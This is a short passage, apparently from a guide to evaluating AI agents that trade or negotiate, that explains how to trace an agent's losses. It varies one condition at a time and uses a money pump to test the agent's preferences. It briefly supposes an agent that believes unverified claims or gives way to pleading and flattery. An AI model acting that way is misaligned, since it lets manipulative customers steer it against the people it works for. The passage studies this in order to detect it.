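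The same approach works for losses in general, with the evaluator repeating the deal and changing one thing at a time. If the loss disappears when the agent receives verified information, the agent was probably too ready to believe what it heard. If it disappears when the customer makes the same request without pleading or flattery, the agent was too eager to please. If it disappears when the agent sees a record of its earlier deals, the problem was memory. A loss that remains after these changes may still come from poor reasoning, so the evaluator needs a money pump to test the agent's preferences. The preferences are the likely cause if the agent keeps paying to trade around a loop in one direction but refuses to trade around it in the other.
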